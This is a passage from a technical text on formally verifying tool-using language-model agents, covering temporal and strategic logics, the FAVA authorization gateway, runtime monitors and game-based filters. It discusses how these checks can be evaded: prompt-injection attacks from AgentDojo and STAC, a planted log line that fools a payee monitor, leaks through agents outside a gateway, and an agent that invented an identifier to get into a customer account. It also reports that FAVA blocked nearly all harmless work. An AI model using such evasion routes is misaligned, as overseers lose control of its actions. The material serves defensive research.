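Suppose B has forwarded customer data from 2 percent of the notes that contained any. If this rate stays the same and the notes are independent, the probability of at least one leak in 50 such notes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. The oracle model shows only that a leak is possible, not how likely it is. A record with no leaks doesn't prove that an agent never leaks, since one that leaks 1 percent of the time would still get through 300 notes without a leak in about 5 percent of cases. The estimate also applies only to the kind of notes B has seen so far. An attacker who puts instructions into a note can make B behave in ways that are very rare in the records.

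| Method | What stands in for the language model | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Any allowed action | No run of the model breaks the rule |
| Workflow graph | Any path through the graph | No order of steps in the graph breaks the rule |
| Learned probabilities | Frequencies in past runs | A violation is unlikely under similar conditions |

### Actions, texts and knowledge

All three methods need a list of the agent's actions. A and B had only a handful between them, but many real agents can write and run code. The single permitted action "run this program" then covers everything the computer can do. A designer can sort actions into groups, as Fang does by kind of component, operation and resource, but if the groups leave out some way of sending data outside, the soundness argument fails. In several incidents in 2026, agents used channels that their designers had assumed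 were closed.

The states are also hard to define, because a language model's next action can depend on every word of its input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so any usable model of the agent has to group them. Fang's 120 states record which kind of step the agent is taking and with which resource. But two of the templates also refer to whether a stored text contains personal information and whether a reply is deceptive. The orchestration layer can detect that an email was sent but not whether it was deceptive, so a person or another program has to judge the text.

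If that judgement is wrong, the proof is about the wrong state. For example, A might write in the note that "a client in Hamburg is about to lose its largest buyer". A filter that looks for customers' names would class this as public, so in the model a run that finishes with this mail would end in n4 instead of s4, and the checker would not count it as a leak.

To use K_B, the designer also has to decide which situations B cannot tell apart. In the bit transmission problem, an agent's local state settled this. For a language model, there are several candidates:

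- Two situations look alike to B if it has received exactly the same text in both.
- They look alike if B would act in the same way in both.
- They look alike if measurements of the network's internal activity give the same result.

The two definitions can give different answers. Suppose the note does carry the mark "customer data", but on page 40 of a long document, where B always overlooks it. B then knows that the note is confidential under the first definition but not under the second, because it treats the document like any other.

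The more situations an agent can tell apart, the more it knows in the sense of K. To check that a secret is kept from B, the designer should therefore use the first definition and also include whatever the language model may have learned in training. If B doesn't know the secret under these assumptions, it doesn't know it under a definition that credits it with less knowledge. For a rule that relies on B noticing something, the first definition credits B with too much, because it assumes B knows everything that follows from the text. The rule "never send what you know to be confidential" would look effective in a model where B knows about the mark on page 40, but it would not stop the actual B.

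### Memory and new versions

Many agents save notes for themselves and read them again days later. Model checking ATL with partial information is undecidable if the agents have perfect memory. Real agents have finite storage, so the problem is decidable for them in principle, but each additional yes-or-no fact that an agent can remember may double the number of states. According to the survey, current verifiers can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while tasks such as software engineering may take 50 to more than 500.

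Long gaps between the steps also make violations harder to detect during execution. Fang's runtime monitor missed 93 percent of the violations because they extended over more steps than its time limits allowed.

An agent's memory is also selective. When a conversation gets too long, many systems replace the older parts with a summary. The summary of B's work might keep the customer's figures but drop the warning that they are confidential. B would then have the data without knowing the fact its rule depends on. A model that gives agents perfect memory would miss this. It is safer to assume that an agent remembers everything when checking secrecy, and that it may forget when checking duties.

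Companies replace language models often, sometimes every few months, and the three methods differ in whether old results still hold afterwards. A proof with an oracle still holds because it made no assumptions about the language model, and a workflow check still holds if the graph stays the same. Learned probabilities describe the old version, so the developers have to collect new runs. A proof about the network itself, like the one for the two aircraft, applies only to particular weights and no longer holds once they change. A new tool adds an action and can invalidate an oracle proof even if the language model stays the same.

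### From rules in ordinary language to formulas

A company is more likely to have the rule "no customer data may leave without approval" than an LTL formula. To translate the rule into a formula, someone has to decide whether one approval covers all later emails, whether a paraphrase still counts as customer data, and how recent the approval must be.

Two of Fang's templates show how much depends on such details. One requires a person to have approved a high-risk tool call in the state immediately before it. If a manager approves the mail and B rereads the note before sending the mail, this violates the formula. The other requires a person to confirm every critical action within k steps after it. An agent could comply by sending the customer's data and getting confirmation within k steps, even though nobody can recall the mail.

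Language models can do the translation, and in the studies that Dantas and colleagues surveyed, the leading models produced valid LTL in over 90 percent of cases. But a valid formula may not mean the same as the original sentence. The survey's main figures on meaning come from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating task descriptions into PDDL, a language for planning problems. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL 96.1 percent of the time, but only 24.8 percent of its translations had the right meaning. The best model with special training reached 34.2 percent.

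GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures probably understate what the models of 2026 can do. They also come from planning problems, not rules of conduct. In a separate test with LTL, 44.4 percent of translations were right at first, and 86.11 percent were right after the user helped clear up ambiguities. The two tests used different tasks and methods, so Dantas and colleagues warn against comparing them. The improvement in the LTL test suggests that many of the errors come from ambiguities a person can resolve.

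Fang's own translator has a similar gap. It mostly matches a sentence to one of the 23 templates. Every formula it produced was valid, but in a test with 23 requirements, its first five suggestions included the right template for only 18 requirements (78.3 percent).

Language models can also write the model of the system. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) uses one to translate a plan into states and transitions, along with LTL formulas, and then runs a model checker on the result. According to the survey, GPT-5 scored 96.3 percent on a combined measure of misses and false alarms when deciding whether plans met their specifications. But nobody verified that the states and transitions meant the same as the plans. A wrong translation of the rule or the plan can make the checker report an unsafe plan as safe.

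Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for nine main claims in this field with GRADE, a scheme from medicine. Two claims get "moderate" and seven get "very low", the lowest rating. One of the two rated moderate is that language models write well-formed LTL. The figures from Planetarium and the speed of Agentproof's checks are rated very low because each comes from a single study with a narrow range of tasks. The ratings are lenient, since the survey starts every claim at "high", whereas GRADE starts observational studies at "low".

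The survey itself has gaps. One person selected its 38 studies. When three of the authors repeated the search in September 2026 and screened the results together, they agreed that 11 relevant papers were missing, including AgentGuard. Ten of these had been available during the original search. The three authors also judged three of the included studies off-topic.

### ATL and knowledge in current work

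Dantas and colleagues looked specifically for strategic reasoning about several agents. They count two multi-agent verification studies among the 38: AgentVerify, and a study of robots in a factory that get their tasks from a language model. Both merge everything into a single automaton, and neither uses ATL. (The survey describes AgentVerify as using CTL, another temporal logic without coalitions, but Fang's formulas are in LTL.)

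A single automaton is enough to find the leak, because ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬leaked covers all runs. But a single automaton cannot express that B alone can leak the data from s2 onwards, or that at the start A can prevent the leak by never writing the note. These facts help an administrator decide whose permission to withdraw, and when. LTL and CTL also have no operator for what B knows, so a check in either logic would not show that B's rule about confidential notes has no effect.

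The survey may also make ATL look less practical than it is. Its complexity table lists ATL with partial information as undecidable, but only the text mentions that this result holds only when agents have perfect memory.

Work from the following months comes closer to the problem but does not fully address it. The repeated search found a program, first published in June 2026, that translates ordinary language into formulas of a strategic logic, but someone still has to supply the model of the agents. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) is about language-model agents that interfere with each other when they work on shared data. It compares records of what the agents did, rather than what they could do, with a formal definition of consistency. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), from August, mentions ATL as the main language for verifying multi-agent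 systems. Its authors knew of no work that had used such verification to check whether language-model agents keep to a negotiation protocol. They check individual messages instead, because full model checking would be too slow for a system in use.

A designer could still write A and B in the input language of MCMAS, as two oracles whose local states record which files and notes the software has delivered to them. The checker could then evaluate all the formulas in the leak example, including those with K_B. The results would show what B can infer from the deliveries and marks that the software records. But if A hints at a customer in a note that counts as public, the model has no state for what B might guess from the wording.

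## A tool-using language-model agent behind an authorization check

A designer who treats a language model as an oracle can prove only what the surrounding software guarantees. A runtime check can strengthen that software by testing each action just before the agent carries it out and blocking any that would break a rule. The check requires no description of how the language model chooses actions, but it covers only the current run and does not verify the agent itself.

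Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, present an authorization check for agents that work with files, program code, chat systems and the network. To find out what rules developers set for coding agents, they collected active GitHub projects that contain an instruction file for them. In 90 percent of the projects, the file had rules about order, such as "do not commit before running tests" (committing records a change in the project's history). Over 40 percent had nested or conditional rules, such as allowing internet access only for one purpose. A fixed list of permitted tools can't express a rule about order, because whether the agent may commit depends on what it has done before.

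### From a request to a decision

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to fix a login fault, commit the change once the tests pass, and send the supplier a report. While looking for the fault, the agent reads a configuration file that contains a password. FAVA handles this in three stages:

1. A language model reads the request, the project's rules and the record of events so far, and fills in a form with five fields: the intent, the assets (here the code and the configuration file), the actions, the obligations (tests before commit) and the sinks, which are the places data can go (here the supplier's server). Each entry points to the evidence for it.
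2. A fixed procedure turns the form into a graph. Reading the file, writing the report and sending it become nodes, and edges show that data flow from one to the next. The node for the file carries the label "secret". Each node also lists the capabilities it needs, such as network access.
3. Z3, the solver that Koleini used to refine his abstractions, looks for a way to grant the necessary capabilities without breaking a rule. If there is none, FAVA refuses the action and returns the path through the graph that caused the conflict.

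While the agent works, FAVA adds its tool calls to the graph and runs the solver again before every action that has an effect.

Zhang and colleagues give two sample rules. Let H[v, ℓ] mean that label ℓ has reached node v, and let A[v, c] mean that v has capability c. "Commit only after the tests have passed" becomes

A[v, commit] → Seen(tests_passed, v)

and "never send secret data over the network" becomes

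∀v ¬(H[v, secret] ∧ A[v, net:send])

Labels travel along the edges, so "secret" passes from the file to the report and on to the node that sends it. That node needs the capability net:send, but the rule forbids a node to have both that capability and the "secret" label. The solver finds no solution, and FAVA blocks the report from being sent. If the agent first runs the report through a tool that the policy lists as a trusted redactor, the label stops there and the solver finds no conflict. Calling the report a summary does not remove the label.

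The commit rule has a gap as written. Once the tests have passed, Seen stays true, so the agent could edit the code again and commit a version that nobody has tested. Temporal logic can close the gap with the operator S ("since"):

commit → (¬edit S tests_passed)

This means that the tests have passed at some point and the agent has edited nothing since.

### What the soundness claim covers

Zhang and colleagues claim that the solver is sound, meaning that the capabilities it grants satisfy all the encoded rules, provided the graph is valid and finite and the translation of the policy is fixed. They also claim that a refused action stays refused if the graph grows only by new labels and data flows, and not by new redactions, exemptions or fulfilled conditions.

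The model here is the graph, and the claim does not reach beyond it. If the language model fails to label the password file as secret, or if the graph has no edge from the file to the report, the solver allows the agent to send the password, and the claim is still true. To carry over to the real system, it needs three assumptions:

- Every effect that matters for security passes through FAVA's gateway before it happens.
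- The software that carries out the actions does nothing beyond the capabilities granted.
- The translation of the policy and the descriptions of trusted redactors are correct.

It is hard to guarantee that every effect passes through the gateway if the agent can run programs. FAVA treats an operating system command as a single sink and doesn't track what the command does. The prototype also doesn't account for tool calls that run at the same time, or for changes between the check and the action.

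FAVA refuses when the form describes the task as sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous, even if the solver finds no conflict. The language model can therefore block an action that the solver would allow, but it can't overrule a refusal by the solver.

### 801 decisions

Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases, each labelled by whether the check should block it. OctoBench contains coding tasks with project instructions, and OpenAgentSafety tests whether agents behave safely. The ActPlane cases come from work on enforcing rules at the operating-system level. The last column of the table gives the calculated score of a filter that refuses everything.

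| Cases | Rightly blocked | Harmless and allowed | FAVA correct | Refusing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, traces | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 | 100% | 60.0% |
| All | 631 of 638 | 94 of 163 | 90.5% | 79.7% |

Refusing everything would have scored higher than FAVA on OctoBench and the same as FAVA on OpenAgentSafety. One of the rival methods, a simple keyword filter, blocked all 359 OpenAgentSafety tasks and also scored 84.4 percent. An agent behind FAVA could have done hardly any of the harmless work in these two benchmarks.

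The perfect score on the 190 traces also shows only that the gateway acts on evidence of a violation, not that it can find any. The benchmark supplies the evidence, and FAVA attaches it to the right nodes. Removing all data-flow edges from the graph left the score at 100 percent. Without these traces, FAVA gets 87.6 percent right, and refusing everything gets 85.8 percent.

Most of the errors come from the language model misreading the text. One harmless task required the agent to format an apology that quoted an offensive remark, and FAVA blocked the task as if the agent were being abusive. In another case, the language model missed a project's rules about tests and exports, so the solver had no rules to enforce and allowed the action.

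The solver is fast. After about 19 seconds to process a request, half of the checks took less than a millisecond. But 521 of the 607 graphs in this test had only one or two nodes, and none had more than ten. The path from the password file to the supplier needs three nodes, so the test shows little about the solver's speed on long tasks.

### Five obligations on recorded runs

FAVA's solver works on labels and edges. A monitor for temporal logic reads the sequence of events directly, and Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested how well that works on attacks that other researchers had already recorded. They ran no agents. Instead, they fed the recordings to MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order temporal logic, which can refer to particular objects and to time limits. With ◆ for "at some earlier time", one of their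 five obligations is

G ∀x (destructive(x) → ◆ approved(x))

The other four require the same approval before an agent disables a protection, pays money, sends data out, or operates a device or changes its settings.

The recordings come mainly from two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. STAC consists of 483 chains of harmless-looking calls that end in a harmful one. Using the obligations, the monitor flagged 71.8 percent of the STAC chains and 70.1 percent of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o. In about half of these successful attacks, it did so before the final harmful call. But it also flagged 29.3 percent of 123 harmless runs, and 79.2 percent of those in the banking tasks.

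Part of the problem is that none of the 6,899 recorded AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user sends one message at the start and never gets another turn. So ◆ approved(x) is always false, and the obligation flags every destructive action. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a set of keywords would give the same results. They found approvals before the change in 52.5 percent of 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline and retail customers and must ask before changing anything. But those runs contain no labelled attacks, so they can't show how many attacks the rules would catch.

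Where the recordings contain more detail, a rule about the past can separate good actions from bad ones. One refined rule flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared in earlier account data:

G ∀p (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p))

Compared with a rule that flags any payment without approval, this reduced the share of harmless runs flagged in the banking tasks from 44 to 24 percent. It also reduced the share of successful attacks flagged from 79.2 to 70 percent.

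An attacker can also tamper with the record of past events. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like an account entry, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94 percent of the runs it had flagged. They then changed the rule to count a payee as known only if the agent's own lookup had returned the name. This stopped all the planted lines they tried, with no loss elsewhere, but it would not stop an attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup.

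The other advantage of this logic is that it can express time limits. If consent to an export expires after 24 hours, MonPoly accepts an export made 12 hours after the consent and flags the same export made after 48 hours. Kekatos and colleagues had to write the logs for this test themselves, because none of the benchmarks record times.

### Checking messages in a negotiation

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* places software between two agents that bargain over two goods, with 100 units of each. Each agent values one good twice as much as the other, and they favour different goods. Their joint value is 400 if each takes all of its favourite and 300 if they split both goods evenly. The software checks their messages instead of doing full model checking, which would be too slow. For instance, it checks that every offer has the right turn number and that neither agent has moved the deadline.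 It returns illegal messages to the sender and forwards legal but odd ones with a warning.

The experiment used two small language models and 30 negotiations per condition. With a fixed message format, every negotiation ended in agreement, whether or not the checks were on. The checks made the results vary less but hardly changed the average value. As a fraction of the best possible value, the standard deviation fell from 0.152 to 0.083 for one model and from 0.066 to 0.058 for the other. In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs and agreed in only 1 of 24 attempts.

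An even split breaks none of the message rules, although it yields only 75 percent of the best value. A rule about single messages can't require a better deal, because what the agents could achieve together depends on private values that the software doesn't have access to. It can't require honest bids for the same reason. In an auction, one model bid its true value in all 30 trials and the other did so in only one, and the rules allow both truthful and untruthful bids.

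### What a check on the past cannot settle

A company may oblige its agent to answer every customer, which is written G (question → F answer) in linear temporal logic. However long a customer has been waiting, the agent could still answer later, so no record of past events can show that it has violated this duty. If the duty has a 24-hour deadline, a monitor can detect a violation, but only after the deadline has passed. A check that can only refuse actions could not have prevented the violation, because the agent broke the rule by doing nothing. The designer can turn the duty into a condition on another action, such as "do not close the case before answering", but the agent can then comply by leaving the case open forever.

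Refusing bad actions doesn't get the work done either. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on τ-bench in which a check blocked up to 94 percent of non-compliant actions, but in most settings the agent completed under 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for this finding "very low". Without the check, the rate of safe and correct completion was between 0 and 2.6 percent, so the figures don't show that blocking lowered it. The check was itself a language model, not a formal monitor. The most common violation was inventing identifiers. When one customer was reluctant to share personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. A rule like the one for payees, which accepts only identifiers from a reliable source, could catch this.

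A check on the past also can't show what several agents could still do. Take agents A and B, which can leak customer data through a shared note. If both work behind the same gateway, FAVA's rule about secret data can stop B from sending the mail, because the label travels from the file to the note to the mail. But suppose B belongs to another company and its calls don't pass through the gateway. A doesn't break the rule by writing the data into the note, because nobody has sent anything yet. B can then leak the data, and the gateway can't stop it.

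Simultaneous actions cause a similar problem. If two agents share a budget of 100 and each asks to spend 60, each request is acceptable given past actions, but together they exceed the budget. The gateway has to consider them jointly or one after the other.

### A filter computed from a game model

With a concurrent game structure, the gateway can test whether safety is still within its power. Suppose it controls A but not B. It needs the set W of states in which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G ¬leaked is true. The algorithm that checked whether the oxygen tank stays out of the heat finds this set by removing states in rounds:

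1. Start with s0, s1, s2 and s3, where nothing has leaked yet.
2. Remove s3, because B has read the note and can send the data.
3. Remove s2, because B can read the note, which leads to s3.
4. Keep s1 and s0, because A can wait there and B can't do any damage.

The filter then allows an action only if the next state will be in W whatever the other agents do at the same moment. In s0, A may read the customer file, since s1 is in W. In s1, the filter blocks A from writing the data into the note, since s2 is not in W. No one had to write a rule against this, because it follows from the goal and from what B can do. If A can also write notes from public information, the filter allows those, because sending them outside leaks nothing.

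A has at least one allowed action in every state in W, because the algorithm removes any state where it has none. So if the system starts in W and the model of the system is right, the system stays in W, whichever language model A runs on. If the gateway also controls B, W grows to include s2 and s3, and the filter only has to stop B from sending in s3.

The same method can help with duties. For a goal written with F, the round in which the backward algorithm adds a state gives the gateway an upper bound on the steps the agent needs to reach the goal from there. If there is a deadline, the filter can refuse any action that would leave too few steps to reach the goal. When there is no time to spare, it allows only actions that bring the goal closer. If the agent then does nothing, the software has to take the step itself or call a person.

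*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that tries each call on a copy of a world model and carries it out only if the result breaks no rule. One rule forbids any state in which open channels lead from a casualty's record to an unauthorised recipient, so the check refuses to open such a channel before any data move. In simulated missions, a planner that did not know the rules broke them most of the time without the check and never with it. After a refusal, four in five episodes still reached a permitted outcome.

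### What the filter costs

A check on the past needs a reliable record and a set of rules. A strategic filter also needs a model of what every agent can do, including those outside the gateway, and language-model agents are difficult to model. If the model leaves out one of B's ways to send data, W is too large, and the filter may let A take the step that makes the leak possible.

The gateway can look up a state in W quickly, but it has to compute W first, which is slow for large systems because of state-space explosion. It has to recompute W whenever an agent gets a new tool or an administrator changes a permission.

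The gateway may also lack full information about the current state. If it can't detect whether B has read the note, it has to track the set of states the system could be in and allow an action only if it is safe in all of them. A model with five states has up to 31 such sets, and one with thirty can have over a billion. The problem is still solvable in principle for a single gateway, but it is undecidable for several gateways that observe different things and have perfect memory, as in the voting case. Dantas and colleagues note that checking ATL takes little computation only under full information, which is the least realistic case for language-model agents.

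Finally, the filter blocks useful work because it is designed for the worst that anyone outside its control could do. Even if B has never forwarded customer data, A can't put any into the note. If B could read the customer file directly, s0 would not be in W, so the filter could guarantee nothing from the start. The company would then have to take a permission away from B before letting either agent run.
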